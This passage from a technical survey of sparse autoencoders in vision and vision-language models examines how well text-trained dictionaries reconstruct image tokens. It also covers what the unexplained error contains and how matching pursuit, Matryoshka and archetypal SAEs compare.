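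In the early layers, image tokens have a higher error and activate more features than text tokens. The curves for images and text converge at around layer 18 of 26. An image token that matches the text baseline could still have a considerable error, since the Gemma Scope SAEs that Delisle and Tan tested leave 12% to 29% of the variance unexplained on ordinary text.

A third measure tests whether the active features relate to the image. For each of 1,000 examples, Venhoff and colleagues excluded very common features and took the three that activated most strongly on any image token. They asked GPT-4o whether any of these features' descriptions strongly matched something in the image. The match rate rises steeply in the middle-to-late layers and also levels off around layer 18.

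A match requires only one suitable feature on one of 256 tokens, so the rate can be high even if the SAE fails to represent most of the image. Pairing the descriptions with the wrong images would show how many matches occur by chance.

Chen, Gallifant and colleagues saw a similar trend in an exploratory test of a LLaVA model based on the first version of Gemma-2B. They applied text-trained SAEs with 16,384 features to the model's image tokens for CIFAR-100 pictures. At layer 0, the most common feature for dolphins was described as relating to cooking recipes and server deployment, and appeared for 30 of 100 pictures. At layer 10, the most common feature was described as relating to underwater animals and marine research, and appeared for 88.

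Some features match the word for what is pictured more than the picture itself. At layer 12, a feature for cloud computing appeared for 89 of 100 pictures of clouds. Such a feature could help identify the class but contribute little to an accurate description of the sky.

Chen and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on the SAE features and report that it did nearly as well as the model's own vision encoder, which had a macro F1 score (accuracy balanced across classes) of 0.85. This is weak evidence of good reconstruction, because even features with random directions might separate 100 classes well when thousands of them are added up over 576 tokens. The post doesn't report a reconstruction error.

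### The effect of vector length

Raw squared error grows with the norm of the activations, so image tokens with larger norms than text tokens would have a higher error even if the SAE missed the same fraction of both.

Longer activations also switch on more features, because Gemma Scope's JumpReLU SAEs have fixed thresholds. Tripling an activation's length roughly triples the values that the encoder compares with those thresholds. Long image tokens could therefore cause both the high error and the dense code in the early layers.

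Ordinary training puts little pressure on the adapter to match the length of Gemma's word vectors. Gemma rescales every vector before a layer's components process it, so the first layer's update is almost the same for a long image token as for a short one pointing in the same direction.

The fall in error with depth is harder to explain by activation length alone. If activations in Gemma lengthen with depth, as they do in GPT-2, squared error would rise even at a constant FVU, so a falling squared error would mean that FVU falls even faster. The match rate is also less sensitive to length, because it depends mainly on which features are strongest. Both points support the late convergence in Gemma, but the size of the early gap between images and text remains uncertain.

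A language model may also be able to use image tokens before they resemble text. LLaVA-NeXT, for example, seems to make little use of its image tokens after layer 12 of 32. If the Gemma model also uses its image tokens mainly in the first half of its layers, it does so before the dictionary trained on text can reconstruct them well.

### Late convergence fails in Llama

Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with more models in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*. They combined three vision encoders (CLIP, DINOv2 and I-JEPA, which was trained to predict hidden parts of images) with three instruction-tuned language models (Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B), and again trained only the adapter.

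Both Gemma models show the late convergence, although with DINOv2 and Gemma-2-2B the curves meet only near the end of the network. In Llama, image tokens remain dense and poorly reconstructed at every layer, and the match rate stays low. Kravets and colleagues conclude that late convergence isn't universal and that Llama's activation space is harder for an adapter to target.

With ordinary training, the Llama models score 39.6% to 41.3% on GQA, slightly worse than the much smaller Gemma-2-2B with each of the same encoders, which suggests that the adapters for Llama may have trained badly. The poor reconstruction could therefore also be a result of the training settings rather than a property of Llama.

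Similarly, the dictionaries that Batra and colleagues adapted suggest that image tokens in LLaVA-MORE, which also builds on Llama-3.1-8B, are closer to text in deeper layers.

### Training the adapter to lower the error

Kravets and colleagues then added the SAE's error to the adapter's training loss. For a set $A$ of layers in the language model, the extra term is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{l \in A}\lVert \hat{v}_l - v_l\rVert_2^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}},$$

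where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual loss for predicting the answer. The vision encoder, the language model and the SAEs stay fixed, so only the adapter can reduce the total. They applied the constraint to the first five layers, because of the sets of layers they tried, this one came closest to the original benchmark performance in Gemma-2-2B with DINOv2.

With the constraint, image tokens match text tokens in error and density (the fraction of features active) from the first layer on, in both Llama and Gemma. On 500 sketches, paintings and other images unlike the training photographs, the average squared error is 6.49, compared with 6.92 on text, and the density is 0.0042, compared with 0.0048 on text. If these values come from the paper's main setup, Gemma-2-2B with 16,384 features per SAE, they correspond to about 69 active features per image token and 79 per text token.

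The effect on performance depends on the language model. The table gives scores in percent without and with the constraint. F1 on POPE combines precision and recall.

| Language model | Vision encoder | GQA, without | GQA, with | POPE F1, without | POPE F1, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | CLIP | 43.0 | 41.0 | 80.2 | 75.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | DINOv2 | 43.5 | 42.1 | 72.5 | 74.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | I-JEPA | 40.5 | 39.2 | 76.4 | 69.1 |
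| Gemma-2-9B | CLIP | 49.6 | 44.2 | 82.5 | 77.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | DINOv2 | 47.4 | 47.3 | 83.0 | 82.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | I-JEPA | 44.9 | 42.4 | 78.5 | 79.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | CLIP | 41.3 | 44.5 | 76.5 | 79.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | DINOv2 | 41.0 | 51.6 | 78.5 | 83.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | I-JEPA | 39.6 | 44.5 | 77.6 | 78.0 |

GQA scores fall in all six Gemma combinations and rise in all three Llama ones. The losses in Gemma-2-2B are small compared with the variation between research groups. Venhoff and colleagues also combined CLIP with Gemma-2-2B, without the constraint, and their model scored 3.4 points lower on GQA than the one built by Kravets and colleagues. The 10.6-point gain for Llama with DINOv2 is much larger, and would make sense if the constraint repaired a badly trained adapter.

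### Does a lower error mean better alignment?

Once researchers train an adapter to lower the SAE's error, a low error mainly shows that the training worked. It could mean that image tokens now consist of text features, but there are easier ways to reduce it. The simplest is to make the vectors shorter. In this invented example, the constraint brings the squared error on images down to the level for text while the fit gets worse:

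| Tokens | Variance | Squared error | FVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 20 | 5 | 0.25 |
| Image, ordinary adapter | 100 | 40 | 0.40 |
| Image, constrained adapter | 10 | 5 | 0.50 |

Kravets and colleagues find that SAEs trained only on text reconstruct image tokens with lower error than text tokens. This is suspicious, and may be because the image tokens have shorter vectors. The error isn't normalised, so we would need the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) to know whether that is the reason.

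The match rate is better evidence of alignment because the adapter's training didn't optimise it directly. For DINOv2 with Gemma-2-2B, the constraint roughly triples the rate on average. The rate reaches 0.63 on familiar kinds of image and 0.58 on the sketches and paintings. The constraint evidently does more than shrink the vectors, at least for the few strongest features.

Kravets and colleagues also tested whether text directions could change the model's description of part of a picture. On 100 photographs, they subtracted the direction for an object from the image tokens that covered it, or added the direction for a different object. A language model scored each new description from 0 (failure) to 2 (the object changed and the rest of the description stayed accurate). The table gives average scores for Gemma-2-2B without and with the constraint. Localisation is the share of strongly activated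 object features whose token lies on the right object.

| Vision encoder | Localisation | Removal, without | Removal, with | Replacement, without | Replacement, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 92.7% | 0.22 | 1.43 | 0.06 | 1.46 |
| I-JEPA | 70.2% | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.81 |
| CLIP | 20.1% | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.18 |

The large improvement with DINOv2 is the best evidence that the constraint gives text directions an effect on image tokens. With CLIP, the constraint also makes image tokens match text in reconstruction error and density, but editing them works slightly less well than without it, so low reconstruction error isn't enough to make edits work. The localisation scores suggest that this is because a CLIP token can activate the feature for a cat even when the cat is elsewhere in the picture. Editing such a token won't reliably change the cat, even if the SAE reconstructs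 the token accurately.

Vector length could also explain part of the DINOv2 result. Kravets and colleagues used a steering coefficient of 10 for all edits. If the constraint shortens the image tokens, the same edit changes them by a larger proportion. The unconstrained models might have failed because the edits were too weak for their longer vectors. Tuning the coefficient separately for each model would rule this out.

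Scoring the constrained tokens with SAEs not used to train the adapter, such as Gemma Scope SAEs with a different dictionary size, would show whether the adapter had overfit to particular SAEs. Splicing the reconstructed image tokens into the model would show whether they preserve the information the model needs to answer questions. Neither Venhoff and colleagues nor Kravets and colleagues report a splicing test.

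### Text SAEs on multimodal data, and the reverse

When Lou and colleagues applied their text-only SAEs to documents with text and images, the SAEs for Chameleon-7B and Anole-7B scored worse than replacing the activations with zeros. These scores are probably prediction losses, which would make the loss recovered negative.

Squared error can also exceed that of a zero vector. Expanding $\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 > \lVert x\rVert_2^2$ gives

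$$\cos(x,\hat{x}) < \frac{\lVert \hat{x}\rVert_2}{2\lVert x\rVert_2}.$$

A reconstruction with the same length as the activation has a larger error than the zero vector whenever the cosine similarity between the two is below 0.5. An encoder can easily produce such a reconstruction if it activates unsuitable features on unfamiliar tokens.

The text SAE's L0 in Chameleon is extreme, at about six times the number of dimensions in the activation. Lou and colleagues attribute this to unfamiliar image tokens, but that can't be the whole explanation. The text SAE for Anole, a version of Chameleon that can also generate images, was not trained on image tokens either, and its L0 is ordinary. A problem in the Chameleon training run is another possible cause.

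In LLaVA-NeXT, the text SAE activates about half as many features as the multimodal one and reconstructs worse. A mismatched encoder can therefore fail by activating too few features as well as too many, so the active fraction alone is not a reliable measure of alignment.

Lou and colleagues also separated the effect of the training data from that of turning a language model into a vision-language model. They trained one text SAE on LLaVA-NeXT and another on Mistral-7B, the language model LLaVA-NeXT is built on. The two SAEs had nearly the same loss on both models, with and without images. Mistral's text SAE apparently still works about as well after the model is fine-tuned to accept images, so the mismatch comes mainly from the image tokens or from other differences between the two datasets.

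In the opposite direction, SAEs trained on LLaVA-NeXT with text and images transferred well to Mistral, with about half the text SAE's loss. This only partly reverses the first test, because the multimodal training documents also contained plenty of text. A full reversal would apply an SAE trained only on image tokens to text. Batra and colleagues have trained such SAEs for LLaVA-MORE, so researchers could measure the error in both directions within one model.

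## What does the unexplained part contain, and can other dictionaries recover it?

In language models, about half of an SAE's error is a linear function of the activation. This suggests that much of the error consists of directions missing from the dictionary or dense structure that a sparse code represents poorly. In vision models, SAEs that choose their features one at a time explain more of the variance with the same number of active features, but it is unclear whether their reconstructions also preserve more of the encoder's performance.

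As with text dictionaries applied to images, error may arise because the dictionary lacks some features or because the encoder chooses or scales them badly. Error also comes from structure in the activation that no small set of fixed directions describes well. A larger dictionary can supply missing features, and a better search can correct the encoder's choices, but neither is sure to help when the activation isn't a sparse sum of fixed directions.

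### Approximating a circle with fixed directions

Suppose a vision encoder represents the orientation of an edge as a point $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$ on a circle. The angle $\theta$ is twice the edge's angle, because an edge turned by 180 degrees looks the same. All orientations are equally common, and the SAE has $n$ evenly spaced directions but can use only one at a time.

If the nearest direction is off by an angle $\delta$, the best strength is $\cos\delta$, which leaves a squared error of $\sin^2\delta$. Averaging over the circle gives

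$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{\sin(2\pi/n)}{2\pi/n}\right).$$

| Directions on the circle | FVU with one active feature |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.182 |
| 8 | 0.050 |
| 16 | 0.013 |
| 32 | 0.003 |

Each doubling of the number of directions cuts the error to about a quarter, but it also doubles the dictionary entries used for a single property. If two features can be active at once, four directions (right, up, left and down) are enough to rebuild any point on the circle exactly, because the circle lies in a plane. Curved structure therefore doesn't have to cause a large error, but avoiding the error takes more dictionary entries or more active features.

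Three directions 120 degrees apart would also be enough if we could choose the strengths separately for each point, since every point lies between two of them. A standard encoder limited to two active features can't compute those strengths, because the correct formula for a feature's strength depends on which neighbour is active with it, and the encoder has only one formula per feature. The resulting error comes from the encoder rather than the dictionary.

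### How much of the error is linear?

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether the error can be predicted from the activation. They used public SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 and looked for the matrix $B$ that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert Bx - \varepsilon(x)\rVert_2^2 .$$

They fitted the matrix on 150,000 activations and scored it on 97,000 others. It explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. The share was lower for SAEs with larger dictionaries or more active features.

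Shrinkage could produce a similar result, because an SAE that returned every activation 10% too short would have an error proportional to the activation. The Gemma Scope reconstructions are about 10% too short. But the predicted error has a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with the activation, so shrinkage can't be the whole explanation.

Missing features would also make the error linear. If the feature directions are at right angles and the SAE lacks the features in a set $U$, then

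$$\varepsilon(x) = \sum_{i \in U} (d_i^\top x)\, d_i = \Big(\sum_{i \in U} d_i d_i^\top\Big)x ,$$

which is a fixed matrix times the activation. Dense noise gives the same result if it fills some directions that the SAE ignores. Linear predictability therefore doesn't show whether a larger dictionary would help. Engels and colleagues extrapolate that some linear error would remain even in very large SAEs, which fits the idea that part of it is dense.

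For the circle, by contrast, with eight directions and one active feature, the best linear prediction explains only 5% of the error, because the error changes direction whenever the SAE switches features. An SAE that covers a curve with many local features would therefore produce mostly nonlinear error.

In the middle layers that Engels and colleagues studied, nonlinear error stays roughly constant as the dictionary grows, when L0 is fixed. Simple curves alone don't explain this, since error on the circle falls quickly as directions are added. The extra entries in larger dictionaries may represent something other than the curves, or the nonlinear error may have another cause.

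To see whether the nonlinear part contains ordinary features, they trained new SAEs on each part of the error from one layer of Gemma-2-9B. The new SAEs left 54% of the variance unexplained in the linear part and 59% in the nonlinear part. Features from the nonlinear part also scored about five percentage points lower on an automated interpretability test. Both differences are small, but they suggest that the nonlinear part contains fewer undiscovered features than the linear part.

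Both parts affect performance, so the nonlinear error isn't harmless noise. When the researchers added either part back to the reconstruction before splicing it into the model, the loss improved roughly in proportion to that part's size.

Engels and colleagues also tested the encoder by replacing it with gradient pursuit, which searches for good features and strengths separately for each activation. With the same dictionary and L0, this lowered total FVU by only 3% to 5% and left the nonlinear error almost unchanged. Poor feature selection therefore appears to be a minor source of error, at least for these SAEs.

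The same regression would take little compute on a vision encoder. For CLIP ViT-B/32, the matrix has about 590,000 entries, and 3,000 images supply 150,000 token vectors. High-norm tokens would again need a separate score.

### Curved structure in real activations

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) looked for curved shapes in Llama-3.1-8B. They wrote prompts that differed mainly in one property, such as the day, the year or the temperature, and examined the activations at layer 19. The activations for days form a circle, those for years a helix and those for temperatures a line. Moving an activation along these shapes changes the model's predictions smoothly, so the model appears to use them.

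The researchers then trained five types of SAE on the same layer and counted how many features each shape required. A shape's explained variance kept rising as more features were included, well past the number needed to span its dimensions. The SAEs used many overlapping features that each covered part of the shape, rather than a compact group. In the shape representing years, some features responded to the last digit and others to the decade.

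Experiments with artificial data show how this depends on L0. Bhalla and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with 512 features on sums of known shapes, including circles, spheres and spirals, in a 128-dimensional space. With about four active features, the SAEs tended to give each shape a compact group of features. Unrelated shapes shared features when fewer were active, and several redundant features covered each point when more were active.

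The main Llama experiments used SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance, so an SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well while splitting a continuous property across several features. This splitting may hurt interpretation more than reconstruction, since no single feature describes the whole property.

Vision activations show signs of similar structure. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, trained an SAE on the output tokens of DINOv2-B with four registers. They found that information about a patch's position is compressed into roughly two dimensions in later layers. They also found that the tokens of a single image form a smooth, low-dimensional set, even with the position information removed.

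The dictionary also contains pairs of nearly opposite directions. SAE strengths can't be negative, so a property that varies both ways along a line needs two entries, like left and right in the circle example.

Fel and colleagues propose an explanation based on attention, which they call the Minkowski Representation Hypothesis. Each attention head outputs a weighted average of vectors, with positive weights, so its output lies inside the region bounded by those vectors. The model then adds the outputs of several heads. Under this hypothesis, a token could be partly a rabbit among animals, brown among colours and fluffy among textures, with each property given by a position between examples rather than by the strength of one direction.

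These observations suggest that a plain sparse sum is an incomplete description of DINOv2, but they don't measure how much reconstruction error the curved structure causes. One test would be to follow a known property, such as orientation, and plot the error along the curve. If local features cause the error, it should peak midway between neighbouring features, as it does on the circle.

Fel and colleagues' SAE leaves less than 12% of the variance unexplained with only eight active features per token and a dictionary of 32,000. Delisle and Tan's SAE for a DINOv2-base encoder with registers left about 43% unexplained with 32 active features. The two SAEs use different layers, and Fel and colleagues also included the CLS and register tokens, which may raise their explained variance. But they trained on about 365 million token vectors before counting augmented copies, compared with 131,000 for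 Delisle and Tan. This is further evidence that poor training accounts for part of the high error in some image SAEs.

### Choosing features one at a time

A standard encoder scores every feature at once. A matching pursuit SAE, which Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) introduced in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, chooses features in sequence. It starts with the whole activation, after subtracting a bias, as the remainder $r^{(0)}$. At each step it does the following:

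1. Find the direction $d_j$ with the largest dot product with the remainder.
2. Use that dot product as the feature's strength.
3. Subtract the feature's contribution and repeat on what is left.

With directions of length 1, the update is

$$r^{(t+1)} = r^{(t)} - \big(d_j^\top r^{(t)}\big)\,d_j, \qquad \lVert r^{(t+1)}\rVert_2^2 = \lVert r^{(t)}\rVert_2^2 - \big(d_j^\top r^{(t)}\big)^2 .$$

The second equation shows that the error can never rise from one step to the next.

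In this invented example, the dictionary contains $d_1 = (1,0,0)$, $d_2 = (0.8,0,0.6)$ and $d_3 = (0,1,0)$. The activation is $(4,1,0)$, which equals $4d_1 + d_3$.

| Step | Remainder | Score of $d_1$ | Score of $d_2$ | Score of $d_3$ | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 1, 0) | 4 | 3.2 | 1 | $d_1$, strength 4 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | $d_3$, strength 1 |
| End | (0, 0, 0) | | | | |

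A TopK encoder that used these scores with $k = 2$ would keep $d_1$ and $d_2$, although $d_2$ scores high only because it overlaps with $d_1$. Even with the best possible strengths, this pair leaves a squared error of 1. A trained encoder can learn to avoid this mistake for some combinations of overlapping features, but not all.

Costa and colleagues compared matching pursuit with standard SAEs on the final layers of SigLIP, DINOv2, CLIP and a standard ViT. They trained on ImageNet-1K for 50 epochs, with dictionaries 25 times as wide as the activation. For the same number of active features, matching pursuit had a higher $R^2$ on all four encoders.

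Matching pursuit also works better when the number of active features changes after training. On DINOv2, its error falls steadily as it adds features, while a TopK SAE's error can rise when it uses more active features than it did in training. The drawback of matching pursuit is that it must search the dictionary again for each active feature.

The gain seems to conflict with the small effect of gradient pursuit on Gemma. One possible reason is that Engels and colleagues kept a dictionary trained for a different encoder, whereas a matching pursuit SAE trains its dictionary with the sequential search. Vision activations may also contain more overlapping features. Running a sequential search on a frozen TopK dictionary for DINOv2 would help distinguish these explanations.

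Costa and colleagues suggest that their SAE recovers some of the nonlinear error, but they describe its better reconstruction as indirect evidence. Applying the linear regression to both SAEs' errors would test the suggestion directly.

The evidence on interpretability is mixed. On artificial data with 20 features arranged as parents and children, matching pursuit recovered the correct features when siblings overlapped little or moderately. L1 and BatchTopK SAEs often merged a child's direction with its parent's (feature absorption). Every method did worse when siblings overlapped strongly. On the real encoders, matching pursuit learned dictionaries whose directions overlap more overall, although the features active together on one token overlap less. The main experiments on these encoders don't measure whether people find the features easier to understand, or how well the encoders perform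 when reconstructions replace their original activations.

### Nested and constrained dictionaries

The loss of a Matryoshka SAE adds up the errors of its nested reconstructions. If $\hat{x}^{(m)}$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ features, the main loss is

$$\sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \lVert x - \hat{x}^{(m)}\rVert_2^2 ,$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of group boundaries. *CFM* (2026), for example, divides 8,192 features for CLIP patches into six groups. The first contains only about 65 features, so it has to cover broad properties, while later groups can add detail.

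*Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proposes this design for CLIP as an alternative to L1 SAEs, which shrink activations, and TopK SAEs, which fix the number of active features. With the smallest dictionaries for CLIP ViT-L/14, the nested losses lower explained variance by two to three percentage points.

The cost was smaller in Llama-3.1-8B. Bhalla and colleagues report these percentages of explained variance for SAEs with 32,768 features:

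| SAE type | L0 of 64 | L0 of 128 | L0 of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 85.8 | 85.8 | 88.3 |
| TopK | 85.2 | 86.1 | 86.2 |
| JumpReLU | 84.1 | 84.6 | 86.7 |
| Matryoshka | 84.7 | 85.1 | 87.5 |

The Matryoshka SAEs score about one point below BatchTopK. The gap may be partly noise, since BatchTopK gained nothing from doubling L0 from 64 to 128. These scores don't measure spliced performance. In the experiment with parents and children, Matryoshka SAEs usually separated the two levels but distorted the relations between siblings. They can therefore give a clearer hierarchy, though not reliably, with slightly worse reconstruction.

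An archetypal SAE instead requires each direction to be a weighted average of real activations, with positive weights that sum to one. This keeps the dictionary close to the data and is meant to make separate training runs produce similar dictionaries. Fel and colleagues used this design for DINOv2, building the directions from 128,000 cluster centres.

The restriction can't lower the best achievable error, because an unrestricted SAE could learn the same dictionary. Its purpose is stability and, possibly, clearer features. In one example from *Archetypal SAE* (2025), a relaxed version of the design separated a rabbit's ears, face, body and paws more clearly than an ordinary TopK SAE did. The score of more than 88% on DINOv2 shows that an archetypal SAE can reconstruct well, but measuring how much the restriction worsens reconstruction would require comparing it with an unrestricted SAE with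 the same settings. Neither the score nor the rabbit example measures spliced performance.

Stability matters most for features that contribute a lot to the reconstruction. In *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-Language Model Embedding Spaces*, Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025) trained BatchTopK SAEs with 4,096 features several times. The average similarity between matching features from different runs was 0.16, but it was 0.92 for the 512 features with the highest total strength, which together accounted for 99% of the strength. Most of the unstable features therefore have little effect on reconstruction error.

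Language models with massive activations can show the opposite pattern. In GPT-2, Delisle and Tan found that 47 of the 50 features whose removal did the most damage had no match in another run. Different combinations of features made up the same dominant direction in different runs. Training with that direction removed made the important features recur much more consistently across runs.

Features can also improve with almost no change in the reconstruction score. At layer 15 of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Liao and colleagues' region penalty raised the overlap between features and coherent image regions from 0.516 to 0.594 but barely changed explained variance.

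### Separate features for images and text

CLIP's final image and text embeddings share one space, but Papadimitriou and colleagues found that an SAE trained on both rarely learns a single feature for, say, dogs in photographs and dogs in captions. In CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP2 and AIMv2, almost all of the reconstruction strength belongs to features that respond only to images or only to text.

The directions themselves are often less specific. Many are nearly at right angles to the difference between image and text embeddings. Papadimitriou and colleagues attribute the separation to the step that keeps only the strongest features. Consider an invented dog direction with these scores:

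| Input | Score | Active above a threshold of 0.5? |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a dog | 0.6 | Yes |
| Caption about a dog | 0.4 | No |
| Other photograph | 0.1 | No |
| Other caption | -0.1 | No |

The direction separates dogs from other subjects much better than it separates photographs from captions. But the feature is active only for photographs, so the SAE needs another feature for captions about dogs.

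This duplication probably has little effect on reconstruction error. An input activates only one of the two dog features, so L0 doesn't rise. Duplication does leave fewer dictionary features for each kind of input, but halving a large dictionary for CLIP's image output lowers explained variance only slightly. With separate features, an input may even need one fewer active feature, because they can include part of the offset between image and text embeddings.

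Matching pursuit produces more features that respond to both images and text than standard SAEs do. Costa and colleagues trained SAEs on equal numbers of image and caption embeddings from COCO, a dataset of captioned photographs. Most features in the standard SAEs responded mainly to images or mainly to captions, while matching pursuit spread its features much more evenly across the range between the two. Costa and colleagues suggest that once matching pursuit has subtracted the part specific to images or text, the remainder contains more shared information.

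The reconstruction curves described earlier come from image encoders' tokens, not from these mixed embeddings, so they don't show that sharing features caused the lower error. Papadimitriou and colleagues found that BatchTopK had the best balance of reconstruction and sparsity among the five methods they compared, even though its features were mostly specific to one modality.

In *Beyond Cross-Modal Alignment*, Yan, Cui and colleagues (2025) trained one TopK SAE on CLIP's image and text embeddings and found that it had the most balanced modality scores of the methods they tested. This need not contradict the work above, because a dictionary with equal numbers of image-only and text-only features would also be balanced. Yan and colleagues also observe that methods with clearer features tend to produce more features specific to one modality. In their tests, the SAE's features were more coherent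 than CLIP's original dimensions, so separating images from text may make individual features easier to interpret.

Researchers could measure how sharing a dictionary affects error by comparing one SAE trained on both kinds of embedding with two separate SAEs, each with half the dictionary size and the same L0. Similar FVUs within each modality would mean that the shared SAE gains little from combining them.
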